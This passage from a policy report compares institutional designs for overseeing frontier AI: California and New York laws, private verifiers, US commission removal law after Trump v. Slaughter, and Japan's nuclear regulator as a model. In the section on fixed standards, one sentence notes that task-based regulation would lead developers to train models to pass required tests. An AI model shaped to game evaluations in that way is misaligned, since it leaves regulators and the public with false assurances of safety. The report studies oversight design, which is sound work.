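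New York's department knows how to examine companies, demand records and question what executives tell it, and it has written cybersecurity rules for banks. It has much less experience testing AI models. Its experience examining companies may still be useful for enforcing a disclosure law, because the office will mostly have to judge whether a company's account of itself is complete. That experience would not be enough if the state ever gave the office power over model releases.

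The risk of capture by industry differs in each case. SB 1047 gave one seat to the AI industry, but its ban on financial interests would probably have excluded anyone with shares in a leading developer. McNerney's commission had two seats for AI businesses and no such ban in the July draft. The signed SB 813 requires the working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies, along with safety experts. This should limit capture mainly on questions where the companies' interests conflict.

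In New York, frontier developers are newcomers among hundreds of banks and insurers, which makes it harder for them to dominate the department. They could dominate its AI office, which is small, depends on their fees and deals with no other industry. Still, relying on these fees is safer than relying on voluntary cooperation, because the law sets them and companies cannot withhold them.

### Do private verifiers solve the problem of independence?

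Supporters of private verification have a good case. A governor can tell a state laboratory to delay a report, but would find it much harder to silence several outside organisations. Private bodies can also pay salaries closer to those in industry, and the state can update its criteria without writing technical tests into law. The Alliance for Secure AI, which backed the commission, told the committee that this division of labour reflects "how serious safety regimes work".

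Under SB 813, the company being assessed may pay the verifier at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. A developer could still switch to a more lenient verifier the next year, and because there are only a handful of frontier developers, losing one client could cost a verifier a large part of its income.

AB 1405 limits other conflicts of interest. Auditors may not assess their own work, and people who had a significant role in the subject of the audit within the past year cannot audit their former employer. But the rule on auditors going to work for companies they have audited became weaker as the bill progressed. An earlier draft barred an auditor from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit, whereas the signed law bars individuals from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor who hopes to be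 hired afterwards therefore still has a reason to go easy on the company.

Neither law makes the findings public. A registered auditor must deliver its report to the company it audited. A verification organisation must report each year to the agency and the legislature on its methods, funding and governance, but not on what it found in any model. An auditor that discovered a developer's safeguards were failing could satisfy both laws while telling only the developer.

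The power to remove verifiers can also allow political influence. A governor who disliked a verifier's conclusions could press the agency to find that the verifier's objectivity was in doubt. Removing a respected organisation this way would be visible. AB 1405 guarantees auditors notice and a chance to respond before they are removed from the register, but SB 813 lets the agency set its own procedure for ending a verifier's designation.

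California will supervise auditors but does not require frontier developers to hire them. Illinois's audit law requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year, publish a summary of the findings, and let the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency see the reports. But according to the committee's description of the bill, no state body approves or removes the auditors.

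A federal draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would combine the two. It would require audits twice a year by verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department's testing centre, which would also receive the results and discipline the verifiers. That would close both gaps, but the centre, whose directors the administration has appointed and removed at will, would decide who may audit OpenAI and Anthropic.

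The independence of private verifiers therefore depends mostly on who chooses, pays and removes them. Anthropic has proposed pooled or public funding so that evaluators don't depend on any one developer, and would let them publish their criticisms without confidential details. The company would be subject to such reviews and may expect to do well in them, but the idea is sound either way. A small board could go further by assigning a verifier to each developer and rotating the assignments. Its members would never need to run a test themselves, which answers most of the Chamber's worry about expertise.

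### The six questions

Neither body was designed to test models or decide on individual releases, so these answers are mostly about the rules and reports around those decisions.

| Question | California's vetoed board | New York's office |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes? | The governor appointed five members, the Speaker two and the Senate Rules Committee two. Each could dismiss their own appointees at will. | The governor appoints the superintendent with the state senate's consent. Voters elect the attorney general. |
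| Who sets the budget? | The bill gave the board no fund of its own, so it would have depended on the state budget. | Large developers pay the office's costs. |
| Who can direct the work? | Nobody could instruct members, but the executive officer served at the governor's pleasure. | The superintendent directs the office, and the governor can put pressure on the superintendent. |
| Who controls publication? | Developers would have published redacted safety plans and audit reports. The attorney general could see the full versions. | The office publishes an annual report, and developers publish their own protocols. |
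| Who decides? | Developers would have tested their models and decided on release. The attorney general could have asked a court to stop an unreasonably dangerous one. | Developers test their models and decide on release. The office can make rules on disclosure but cannot block a model. |
| Who can review? | A court would have ruled on any injunction or penalty. | Courts rule on penalties and can hear challenges to the office's rules. |

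## American commissions and the president's power to dismiss their members

Congress could create a federal AI commission with several members and legal powers of its own, instead of relying on the Commerce Department's small testing centre. Until 2026, it could probably have barred the president from dismissing those members for political reasons. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) ended that option for commissions that enforce the law. Congress might still be able to protect the members of a body that only tests models and reports its findings.

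### From Humphrey's Executor to Slaughter

The Constitution requires the Senate's consent for the president to appoint senior officials, but it does not specify how they can be dismissed. In Myers v. United States (1926), the Supreme Court held that the president could dismiss a postmaster without asking the Senate. The Court reasoned that a president who must see that the laws are carried out has to be able to remove the people who carry them out.

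Nine years later, in Humphrey's Executor, the Court made an exception for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Its five commissioners serve seven-year terms, no more than three may come from one party, and the law allowed a president to dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative commissioner, without giving any of these reasons. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary. The Court ruled unanimously for the executor. It reasoned that the FTC partly filled in the details of legislation and partly judged cases, so its members did not exercise the president's power and did not have to obey him. Congress went on to create dozens of similar commissions.

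In Seila Law (2020) the Court refused to extend this protection to agencies with one leader. It struck down the rule shielding the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from dismissal, and in Collins v. Yellen (2021) it did the same for the Federal Housing Finance Agency, as Ballotpedia notes. An American agency of this type could therefore no longer have a protected single commissioner, which some Canadians wanted for AI. But in Seila Law, Chief Justice John Roberts suggested that Congress could fix the problem by turning the Bureau into a commission. For the next six years, Congress could still protect a board's members from dismissal by the president.

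In March 2025 Donald Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. He did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct. The Supreme Court heard Slaughter's case in December 2025 and ruled against her by six votes to three on 29 June 2026. Roberts wrote that the FTC makes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies, and that because these are all executive powers, the president must be able to dismiss the people who use them. The Court also overruled whatever was left of Humphrey's Executor.

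The FTC keeps its powers and its seats, but the president can now dismiss its members without cause. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the same is probably true of members of dozens of other commissions. It would also be true of members of an agency that licensed AI models, because the agency would write rules on which models need a licence, decide developers' applications and take offenders to court.

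### The Federal Reserve and what the Court left open

On the same day, the Court protected one commission, the Federal Reserve's board of governors. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) reports that the Court upheld the governors' removal protection by five votes to four. Trump had tried to dismiss one of them, Lisa Cook, over allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Allows Federal Reserve Governor To Remain In Office* (2026) quotes Roberts on the country's "tradition of central banking protected from political interference". But the Court did not define what counts as sufficient cause, so Trump could try again, as Semafor's *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings* points out.

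The Federal Reserve's exception rests on its resemblance to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early Congresses kept partly outside the president's control. AI regulation has no such historical predecessor, although one reason for protecting a central bank might also apply to it. Politicians may prefer a boom before an election to stable prices after it, and a president might similarly want a popular AI product on sale before its risks are clear. Justice Sonia Sotomayor asked in her dissent why the principle should stop at monetary policy, and the majority's answer was essentially historical.

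Testing is more promising, because a board that tested models and reported to Congress might have members whom the president could not dismiss. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies to help it with its own functions, and it cited an earlier case that treated powers "of an investigative and informative nature" as help to Congress. The Government Accountability Office already audits federal spending for Congress, and only Congress can remove its head, who serves for 15 years.

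It is unclear how much power such a board could have over developers. Roberts also wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties. Testing models under voluntary agreements seems legally safe, but fining a company that refused to hand over its model probably would not be. Sotomayor thought the ruling might even reach the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates accidents. A congressional tester would also need secrets about weapons and cyber-attacks from intelligence agencies, which answer to the president.

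The head of the Commerce Department's testing centre might be easier to protect than a commissioner. Older cases allow Congress to limit the dismissal of some "inferior officers", who work under a department head and have limited duties. The Court did not overrule those cases, but the Congressional Research Service thinks the Court's reasoning puts them in doubt. If they survive, an act establishing the centre in law could perhaps require the Secretary to give a reason before dismissing its director.

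Ordinary federal judges have life tenure, which Slaughter does not affect, so Congress could still have them review emergency orders against a model.

### Why the president should be able to dismiss them

Roberts's case for presidential control is largely about blame. Before 1787, most American states had governors who could act only with the consent of a council, and the framers had seen how this worked. Charles Pinckney told the Constitutional Convention that a capable council would thwart a president, while he could hide behind a weak one. Alexander Hamilton wrote that having several people in charge "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". The framers chose a single president partly so that voters would know whom to blame.

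If five AI commissioners with seven-year terms approved a model that criminals then used to shut down hospitals, a president elected the next year on a promise of stricter controls could not replace them. Likewise, commissioners chosen by a cautious president could hold back useful models long after voters had elected a bolder successor. It is hard to explain to voters why a former president's appointees should make the final decision on how much danger the country accepts.

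Commissions are also less free of politics than their defenders sometimes suggest. Roberts quoted an article in which Elena Kagan, one of the dissenters, argued as a law professor that insulating officials from the president tends to give Congress more influence over them. A congressional committee chair can threaten a commission's budget, yet most Americans cannot vote for or against that chair. Roberts also argued that if Congress could protect officials from dismissal whenever this seemed reasonable, its power would have no clear limit, and it could take over the Environmental Protection Agency, the Commerce Department and most of the Justice Department in the same way.

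This argument is strong for policy but weaker for individual cases. Americans vote for a president on everything from taxes to war, so they can hardly use that vote to judge the approval of one model. A president in a second term cannot run again. Sotomayor pointed out that presidents could already choose the FTC's chair, influence its budget and dismiss members for neglect or misconduct. The FTC's priorities changed markedly from one administration to the next even while its members were protected from dismissal at will. That protection mainly kept commissioners from being dismissed for decisions the president disliked.

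Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with Roberts but worried about the result. Congress had given commissions power to write rules and judge cases, perhaps because it thought the president would not control them. Now he does, and a company he disfavours could escape one agency only to face another. Anthropic had to deal with both the Pentagon and the Commerce Department in 2026, and a licensing agency would give a hostile president one more way to punish it. Congress could pass a bill to take back some of these powers, but the president could veto it. In this respect, creating an AI licensing agency is riskier than it was before Slaughter.

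### White House review of independent agencies

Trump had begun to bring the commissions under his control well before the ruling. His Executive Order 14215, of 18 February 2025, required independent agencies to send their important draft rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that already reviewed rules from ordinary departments. It also let the president's budget director set performance standards for the agencies' leaders and adjust how the agencies spent money. It barred officials from adopting legal interpretations that contradicted the president's or the attorney general's. The order exempted the Federal Reserve's monetary policy decisions, but not its supervision of banks.

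Under the order, an AI commission would have to show the White House a draft rule on which models need a licence. Operational independence permits this kind of general direction, but the clause on legal interpretation goes further. If the president decided that "serious risk" in a licensing act covered only physical injury, the commission could not refuse a model a licence on the grounds that it might cause a financial crash.

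The president can also influence a commission by giving its chair a second job. Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman of the FTC in January 2025, now sits on the Super Intelligence Force, so he helps make the government's AI policy while leading an agency that can sue AI companies for deceiving customers. When the Court ruled, the FTC had only two of its five members, neither of them a Democrat, so nobody from the other party could publish a dissent if he dropped a case.

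Staff below the commissioners may also become easier to dismiss. Gorsuch noted that a 2026 rule exempted tens of thousands more federal posts, including some in independent agencies, from the usual job protections because they involve policy. An AI commission's engineers should not fall into that group if they only test models, but they might if they also advise on whether to license them.

### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

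The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is an obvious model for an AI licensing agency, because nobody may build or run a commercial reactor in the United States without its permission. It has five members, who serve staggered five-year terms, and no more than three may come from one party. Its staff assess a reactor's safety, an advisory committee of outside experts gives an opinion, and the commissioners vote on major licences. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, a reorganisation let the chair act alone in an emergency. An AI commission could copy this rule, which would address much of the worry that boards are too slow.

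On 13 June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Trump had first appointed Hanson, a Democrat, in 2020, and Joe Biden later made him chair. Hanson said Trump had removed him without cause. The dismissal came a year before Slaughter, when Humphrey's Executor was still formally the law. Another commissioner soon resigned, and by August the NRC had only three members, the minimum for a valid vote.

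Three weeks before dismissing Hanson, Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its rules and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. In December 2025 NRC staff finished their safety review of a reactor that TerraPower plans to build in Wyoming. The review took about 18 months, instead of the 27 they had first planned.

The review's speed does not prove that it was weaker. Congress had told the NRC to work faster in a 2024 law that both parties supported, and the staff had begun work on TerraPower's application under Biden. Any effect of Hanson's dismissal would be harder to see. A commissioner with doubts about a reactor might vote for it anyway for fear of being dismissed too, and the published vote would not reveal those doubts.

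Trump's order also told the NRC to cut the advisory committee's work to the legal minimum. That minimum survived because Congress had written the committee's duties into statute. The legal limit on dismissing commissioners did not protect Hanson from being fired. For an AI commission, a detailed duty to test models and publish the results may matter more than a promise that its members are safe from dismissal.

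### What a federal AI commission could keep

In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license developers of advanced AI. That year Senator Michael Bennet also reintroduced a bill for a five-member commission on digital platforms, with a remit much broader than frontier models. In September 2025 Blumenthal and Hawley proposed a bill that would instead put a compulsory testing programme in the Department of Energy. After Slaughter, the president could dismiss the commissioners as well as the energy secretary, so these approaches differ less than they appear to.

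A commission could still have many of the features that its supporters want:

| Feature | Can Congress still require it? | How a president could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Several members | Yes. | Dismiss some and leave their seats empty. |
| Fixed, staggered terms | Yes, but only as a limit on how long members serve. | Dismiss a member before the term ends. |
| Dismissal only for cause | Almost certainly not, if the commission enforces the law. | Ignore the rule, as Trump did at the FTC. |
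| A limit on members from one party | Probably. The Court did not rule on such limits. | Dismiss the other party's members, or appoint independents who share the president's views. |
| Published votes and reasons | Yes. | Dismiss members who dissent. |
| Rules on expertise | Probably, and the Senate can reject unqualified nominees. | Choose experts mainly for their loyalty. |
| Funding from developers' fees | Yes. | Use the budget office to control spending. |

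Published votes keep much of their value even when commissioners have no protection against dismissal. A president could dismiss a commissioner who voted against a favoured company's model, but the public would know how she had voted. Publishing votes is a weaker safeguard than job security, since some members will stay silent to keep their jobs. It is still better than the Commerce Department's present arrangement, under which staff may object to a decision without anyone outside the department hearing of it.

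The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could also set a quorum or require more than a simple majority. Suppose a five-member AI commission needed four votes to act, and the president's party held three seats. Any decision would need the vote of at least one member from outside that party. If the president dismissed both of the members from outside the party, the remaining three could not act.

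How well that deadlock would protect the public depends on whether developers need a licence to release a model. If they do, no new model could come out, and the president would have a strong reason to fill the empty seats. If developers may release a model unless the commission objects, dismissing two members would leave the commission unable to block a release. A president who wanted fewer restrictions could then get them without changing the law. Congress should therefore write the rules on voting and release together.

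A four-vote rule has drawbacks even when every seat is full. Two members could hold up a harmless model or, under the other rule, let a dangerous one through. A president could also argue in court that the rule gives the minority control over executive power. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules for agencies, but a rule meant to restrain the president would be harder to defend.

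Congress could limit the effect of the president's dismissal power by separating the tester from the licensing agency. An independent board could evaluate models for Congress and publish its findings, while a commission or cabinet secretary under the president's control decided on licences. The president would then answer for the release of a dangerous model, as Roberts's argument requires, but could not dismiss the people who had warned about it. The plan's main weakness is that a board without the power to compel access to models would need developers' cooperation, unless the licensing agency refused to consider models the board had not tested. A court would have to decide whether this testing requirement made the board part of the executive.

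### The six questions

The NRC licenses reactors, so in this table its safety reviews correspond to evaluation and its licences to release decisions.

| Question | Evaluation | Release decision |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes? | The NRC hires its own technical staff, who mostly have civil service protection. | The president appoints the five commissioners with the Senate's consent and chooses the chair. After Slaughter he can probably dismiss any of them at will. |
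| Who sets the budget? | Congress, year by year. Fees from the nuclear industry cover most of the cost. | The same budget pays for licensing decisions. |
| Who can direct the work? | The chair and commissioners direct the staff. The president has ordered faster reviews. | The president can set deadlines, and the White House reviews important draft rules. |
| Who controls publication? | The NRC publishes its safety reviews but withholds security details. The advisory committee publishes its own opinions. | The commissioners publish their votes on major decisions. |
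| Who decides? | The staff reach the technical findings. | The commissioners vote on major licences, and the chair can act alone in an emergency. |
| Who can review? | The advisory committee examines the staff's work. | Federal appeals courts can review licensing decisions. |

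## Japan's nuclear regulator: from a ministry to a five-member commission

Until the Fukushima accident of 2011, Japan regulated nuclear safety from inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In 2012 it gave the job to a five-member commission, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which can refuse to let a reactor run. The industry and many of the officials stayed the same, so the change allows an unusually close comparison of the two arrangements. But the accident also brought stricter safety standards and turned much of the public against nuclear power, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the new arrangement.

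### A safety agency inside the economy ministry

From 2001 the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) inspected Japan's reactors and reviewed applications to build them. It belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), whose energy agency promoted nuclear power. Japan already had a five-member Nuclear Safety Commission, which checked NISA's reviews but could only advise.

Japan had also joined the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety. Article 8 obliges each country to ensure an "effective separation" between its regulator and any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. The treaty doesn't require a commission, or even a separate ministry, so Japan could argue that a distinct agency inside METI was enough. In 2007 a review team from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found NISA "effectively independent" of METI's energy agency and suggested only that the law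 could make this clearer.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the cooling systems at Fukushima Daiichi, a plant run by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and three reactors melted down. That spring another IAEA team told Japan to preserve its regulator's independence "in all circumstances", according to The Japan Times (2011), and the government planned to separate NISA from METI.

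Japan's parliament, the Diet, appointed an independent commission to investigate. It reported in July 2012 that the accident was "manmade" and resulted from collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. Its evidence of capture included three failures:

- Tsunami risk: NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. NISA knew that TEPCO had taken no measures against this, but gave it no specific instructions.
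- Power cuts: regulators told the operators that they did not need to plan for a long loss of power, and then asked the operators to write the justification.
- Foreign lessons: after the attacks of 11 September 2001, American regulators made plants prepare for the loss of large parts of a site. NISA did not pass these measures on to TEPCO. The inquiry thought they might have prevented the accident.

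The inquiry blamed the system more than any individual, and none of these findings involves a minister ordering NISA to be lenient with TEPCO. The inquiry also thought NISA lacked the expertise to challenge the companies it regulated. Moving the regulator out of METI could remove the conflict of interest, but five independent commissioners who knew less than TEPCO might still have accepted the company's assurances about the sea wall.

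### Five commissioners and a ban on going back

According to the founding act of Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), the Fukushima accident revealed the problems of having one organisation both promote and regulate nuclear power (Nuclear Regulation Authority, 2012). The act places the NRA under the Environment Ministry but requires its chairman and four commissioners to "exercise their authority independently".

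The prime minister appoints the five members of the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) for renewable five-year terms with the consent of both houses of the Diet. He can dismiss a member for incapacity, breach of duty or unbecoming conduct, but he must first hear the NRA's opinion and get the consent of both houses. Members of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had weaker protection even before the Supreme Court's ruling in June 2026, because a president never needed the Senate's consent to dismiss one.

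The commissioners decide by majority vote, and at least three must attend. In a nuclear emergency the chairman can act alone on certain matters and report to the others afterwards. The act requires "thorough disclosure" of the NRA's information. It doesn't mention open meetings, but the NRA streams its regular meetings online, so the public can see when members disagree.

The act also has a "no-return rule". According to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's English translation, it forbids officials of the NRA's secretariat to transfer to any government organisation that promotes nuclear energy, with exceptions allowed only during the first five years. Japanese civil servants often move between posts, so without the rule, an inspector who expected to work for METI the following year would have had a reason not to annoy it.

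The rule's drawback is that it closes off many of the jobs an ambitious official might want later. Advisers quoted by JAIF, the nuclear industry's association, called it an obstacle to hiring good people. In July 2026 Shimbun Akahata (2026), the Communist Party's newspaper, published an editorial against relaxing the rule.

The rules on choosing commissioners were weaker. In 2012 the government decided to exclude candidates who had worked for a nuclear operator in the previous three years, according to Eco-Business' *Rules for selecting members of new nuclear regulatory organization decided*. But this was a guideline, and the act itself bars only people who currently work for the industry. The first five commissioners also served for months without the Diet's approval. The Japan Times (2013) reports that Prime Minister Yoshihiko Noda had avoided a vote because he feared a split in his party.

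In 2014 Prime Minister Shinzo Abe replaced two of the NRA's five commissioners, including a fierce critic of the industry's safety practices. One of the new members had received more than ¥10 million for research from nuclear-related bodies over the previous decade, according to The Japan Times (2014), and opponents said the change undermined the NRA's independence. The other, the geologist Akira Ishiwatari, cast the NRA's best-known dissenting vote in 2023. Appointing members gave Abe influence over the commission, but he could not predict how each would vote years later.

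### The vote on reactors older than 60 years

After Fukushima, Japan limited reactors to 40 years of operation, with one possible extension of up to 20. By 2022 the government wanted to use more nuclear power and proposed not counting time reactors had spent shut down for safety reviews. A reactor shut down for ten years could then run until it was 70.

The proposal moved the limit on a reactor's working life from the NRA's reactor law to an electricity law under METI. The NRA had already said in 2020 that how long a reactor operates was a matter of energy policy. Under the proposal, the NRA would check how well old reactors were ageing. According to METI, operators would need the NRA's permission to continue beyond 30 years, and would have to renew it at least every ten. The new rule gave up part of the protection that the old limit gave the public against engineers' mistakes, though it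 sounds reasonable for a minister to decide how much electricity a country needs and leave engineers to judge whether a steel vessel has become brittle.

The NRA approved a draft on 21 December 2022, according to World Nuclear News' *Cabinet approves change in Japanese nuclear policy*. On 8 February 2023 it postponed the final decision because Ishiwatari objected, according to Japan Press Weekly's *Use of over 60-year-old NPPs is reckless in quake- and tsunami-prone Japan* (2023). Two days later the cabinet adopted its plan anyway, including longer lives for old reactors, Claims Journal (2023) reports. At an extraordinary meeting on 13 February, the NRA approved the change by four votes to one. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the NRA normally decides by consensus and that many of the 1,749 public comments it received opposed the change.

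Ishiwatari argued that no new scientific or technical finding justified the revision and that it did not make reactors safer. He also objected that, because time spent under review no longer counted, the longer and more carefully the NRA examined a reactor, the older it could be when it ran.

Tomoyuki Sugiyama voted for the change but complained about the government's timetable, saying that a deadline set from outside had rushed the commission's discussion. Another supporter, Nobuhiko Ban, was uneasy about approving the framework before the NRA had worked out how to examine reactors more than 60 years old.

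The preparations were also less independent than the public meetings suggested. In December 2022 the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC), a group opposed to nuclear power, published leaked documents about contacts between the NRA's staff and METI. The NRA then admitted that its staff had met METI officials seven times that summer, before the commissioners formally took up the subject. Former METI officials held the top three posts in the secretariat, which the no-return rule allows because it restricts moves back to METI, not moves from METI to the NRA. The NRA later extended its rules on disclosing meetings with power companies to cover meetings with the ministries that promote nuclear energy.

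The government had considerable influence over this decision. The cabinet would hardly have adopted the policy three days before the vote if it had expected to lose. But there is no public evidence that a minister instructed any commissioner, and the members could have delayed the vote again or refused. Ishiwatari lost the vote, but because he was protected from removal, he could give his reasons for opposing the government in public and keep his seat until his term ended in September 2024.

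### The refusal at Tsuruga

In November 2024 the NRA refused to let the Japan Atomic Power Company restart unit 2 of its Tsuruga plant. This was the first refusal under the post-Fukushima standards, and ABC News called it a setback for the government's efforts to restart reactors faster.

The 2013 standards forbid reactor buildings above active faults, broadly those that have moved in the past 120,000 to 130,000 years. Expert panels concluded in 2013 and 2015 that such a fault lay under Tsuruga 2, according to World Nuclear News' *Tsuruga 2 non-compliant with safety standards, regulator rules* (2024). The company disagreed and applied to restart the reactor in November 2015.

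The review took nine years, partly because the company had altered records of its drilled rock samples and the NRA paused the review while it investigated. On 26 July 2024 the review team concluded that it could not rule out an active fault directly beneath the reactor. According to Kamisawa's *Denial of Approval to Restart due to Active Fault*, the NRA then published a draft refusal and asked for public comments before making the decision final on 13 November. The company can apply again with new evidence.

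Ishiwatari led the earthquake side of the review until he left the commission that September. If the prime minister could have dismissed him at will after his 2023 dissent, someone else might have been in charge of the Tsuruga case. The outcome might have been the same, but the company and the public would have had more reason to suspect political influence.

The refusal was legally easier than a decision to withhold an AI model would be. Geologists still had to judge uncertain evidence, but the company had to supply the proof, and the commissioners had to refuse if they could not exclude an active fault. The company knew this rule before it applied. Because the standards already set how much doubt to tolerate, the commissioners did not have to weigh Japan's need for electricity against the risk of an earthquake.

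### Slow reviews, old staff and false data

Critics in industry and government think the NRA is too slow. Japan burns imported fuel while the commissioners deliberate, and they do not bear the cost. *Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2026* (2026) reports that after more than 14 years, Japan had restarted 15 of the 33 reactors that could still operate. Kim reports in *Japan regulator to pause Chubu Electric nuclear power plant review pending report* that Chubu Electric Power estimated restarting its Hamaoka plant would save about ¥260 billion a year.

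Hamaoka also shows why speed is risky. In January 2026, more than a decade after Chubu applied to restart two reactors there, it emerged that the company had falsified earthquake data. The NRA paused its review and sent inspectors, and in July it announced that Chubu had tried to hide evidence from the investigation. In September the company's president and chairman resigned and Chubu withdrew its applications, according to AsiaOne's *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026). A faster regulator might have approved the reactors based on the false data. But the case doesn't show that slow reviews work well either, since the falsification had gone on for years while the NRA relied on the company's figures.

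Opponents of nuclear power make the opposite complaint. In June 2026 the Communist legislator Tomo Iwabuchi accused the NRA of streamlining reviews and loosening rules at the industry's request, Shimbun Akahata reports. She could point to the deadlines for backup facilities that would cool a reactor remotely after a terrorist attack. Operators missed the five-year deadline at 11 of 12 reactors, according to The Japan News' *NRA Looks to Review Deadline for N-Plants to Install Anti-Terrorism Facilities* (2026). The NRA enforced that deadline in 2020, and a reactor at Sendai shut down. In August 2026 it extended the deadlines instead, which averted another shutdown, Ziegler reports in *Japan verlängert die Fristen für Anti-Terror-Anlagen in Atomkraftwerken* (2026).

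The NRA's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, denied that this was deregulation and said a regulator should not enforce "rules that cannot be followed". He may be right about the construction schedules. But companies that expect an extension have less reason to hurry, and the NRA changed its approach while the government was pushing for more nuclear power. The extension supports Iwabuchi's complaint more strongly than slow reviews support the claim that the NRA obstructs the industry.

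The NRA also drew most of its first staff from NISA and other government bodies, a problem that no appointment rule could solve. NISA's engineers still had useful skills, and nobody else could have kept inspecting the reactors in an emergency. But they brought their habits and professional friendships with them. *Government to Establish ‘Command Center’ for Developing Nuclear Power Personnel* (The Japan News, 2026) reports that about half of the NRA's staff are now in their fifties or older. It also describes a planned body in which the NRA would sit with METI and the power companies to tackle the shortage of nuclear workers.

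Some newer staff come directly from industry. CNIC's *The Nuclear Regulation Authority should implement strict regulations to ensure its independence* (2026) objects that companies regulated by the NRA, and their subcontractors, have lent it staff who work in its licensing departments. CNIC concedes that these staff are a small share of the 1,064 employees and are barred from work involving the company that sent them. Such rules limit favours to an employer, but they don't stop staff from sharing the industry's assumptions about which risks matter. Shared assumptions of this kind were much of the trouble at NISA.

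An IAEA team examined the NRA again in early 2026. Japan's Permanent Mission in Vienna said the team had observed "a highly independent regulator". The NRA's public dissents and its refusal at Tsuruga make that assessment more credible than the praise for NISA in 2007, but the earlier praise is a reason not to rely on peer review alone.

### A licence for reactors and a licence for models

An AI licensing body would be much like the NRA, because a developer would need permission before releasing a frontier model, as a Japanese operator does before running a reactor. A slow commission would then be expensive for developers but relatively safe for the public.

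In both nuclear power and AI, most of the experts work for the regulated companies. The false data from Hamaoka show the risk of relying on developers' own test results. An AI regulator would need access to run its own tests and enough skilled people to notice when a result looks wrong. AI results are easier to check in one respect, because an earthquake cannot be repeated but a tester with access to a model can repeat many evaluations in days.

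The comparison is weaker on standards. Nuclear engineers have decades of operating experience and internationally agreed safety standards, even if they argue about particular faults, while AI researchers have no comparable agreement on how to tell whether a model is safe. A commission that had to license models today would make much of its policy case by case, so it would need more political guidance on acceptable risk than the NRA needed at Tsuruga.

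Fixed standards can also mislead. Ten years after the accident, a private review by the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident contrasted "homework style" regulation with a system driven by objectives. Under homework-style regulation, the regulator sets tasks and treats a plant that completes them as safe. Under a system driven by objectives, the regulator sets an aim, such as protecting residents from harm in an accident, and the operator works out how to meet it. An AI regulator that only set tasks would encourage developers to train their models to pass the required tests.

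AI also changes much faster than nuclear power. Japan has a few dozen reactors, which stay in place and change little from one decade to the next. A frontier model can be out of date within a year, and developers can update it after release or offer it from another country. A nine-year review like the one at Tsuruga would outlast many generations of models. An AI commission could copy the NRA's appointment rules and open votes, but it would need deadlines measured in weeks and the power to suspend models after release.

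Elected politicians in Japan also have a say after the NRA has finished its review. By custom, not law, a power company seeks the local governor's consent before it restarts a reactor. Niigata's governor approved the restart of TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in November 2025, and one of its reactors started up in January 2026. The governor can say that voters do not accept the remaining risk, but cannot declare a reactor safe if the commission has refused it. For AI, a minister could have the power to block a model that a commission had cleared, but not to clear one that it had rejected.

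In February 2024, Japan set up its AI Safety Institute inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that METI oversees, rather than following the NRA model. The institute only evaluates and advises, so the conflict of interest is milder than NISA's. The conflict would become serious if Japan gave the institute power over model releases.

### The six questions

For the NRA, evaluation means its safety reviews, and the release decision is its permission to operate a reactor. The same commission controls both.

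| Question | Evaluation | Release decision |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes? | The secretariat's staff work under the chairman. They may not transfer to ministries that promote nuclear energy. | The prime minister appoints the five members with the consent of both houses. He can dismiss them only on stated grounds and usually needs both houses to agree. |
| Who sets the budget? | The government proposes it as part of the Environment Ministry's budget, and the Diet approves it. | The same budget pays for licensing decisions. |
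| Who can direct the work? | The chairman directs the secretariat, whose senior officials have often come from METI. | Nobody may instruct the members on a case, but the cabinet and the Diet can change the law they apply. |
| Who controls publication? | The NRA, which has a statutory duty to disclose its information. | The members debate and vote in public. |
| Who decides? | Staff and outside experts examine the evidence, and the commissioners settle the finding. | The commissioners, by majority vote. A governor can still withhold consent to a restart. |
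| Who can review? | IAEA teams review the NRA's methods, and outside scientists can challenge published findings. | Courts can hear cases from operators and residents. In 2016 a court halted two reactors at Takahama that the NRA had cleared. |

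## The Bank of England and the Information Commission: ministers set aims and boards decide

Japan's nuclear commission controls both the safety review and the decision to run a reactor. The Bank of England has a narrower independence. Elected politicians set the inflation target, and a committee sets the interest rate meant to achieve it. This is probably the best-known example of operational independence, but it relies on a target that anyone can check, and AI safety has no such target. The Information Commission, which replaced Britain's single data protection commissioner in September 2026, also works without one.

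### How the law divides the work

Until May 1997 the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Britain's finance minister, set interest rates. A chancellor could cut them before an election, and the resulting inflation would come after it. Gordon Brown, the new Chancellor, gave the decision to a new Monetary Policy Committee at the Bank of England, and Parliament wrote the change into law the following year.

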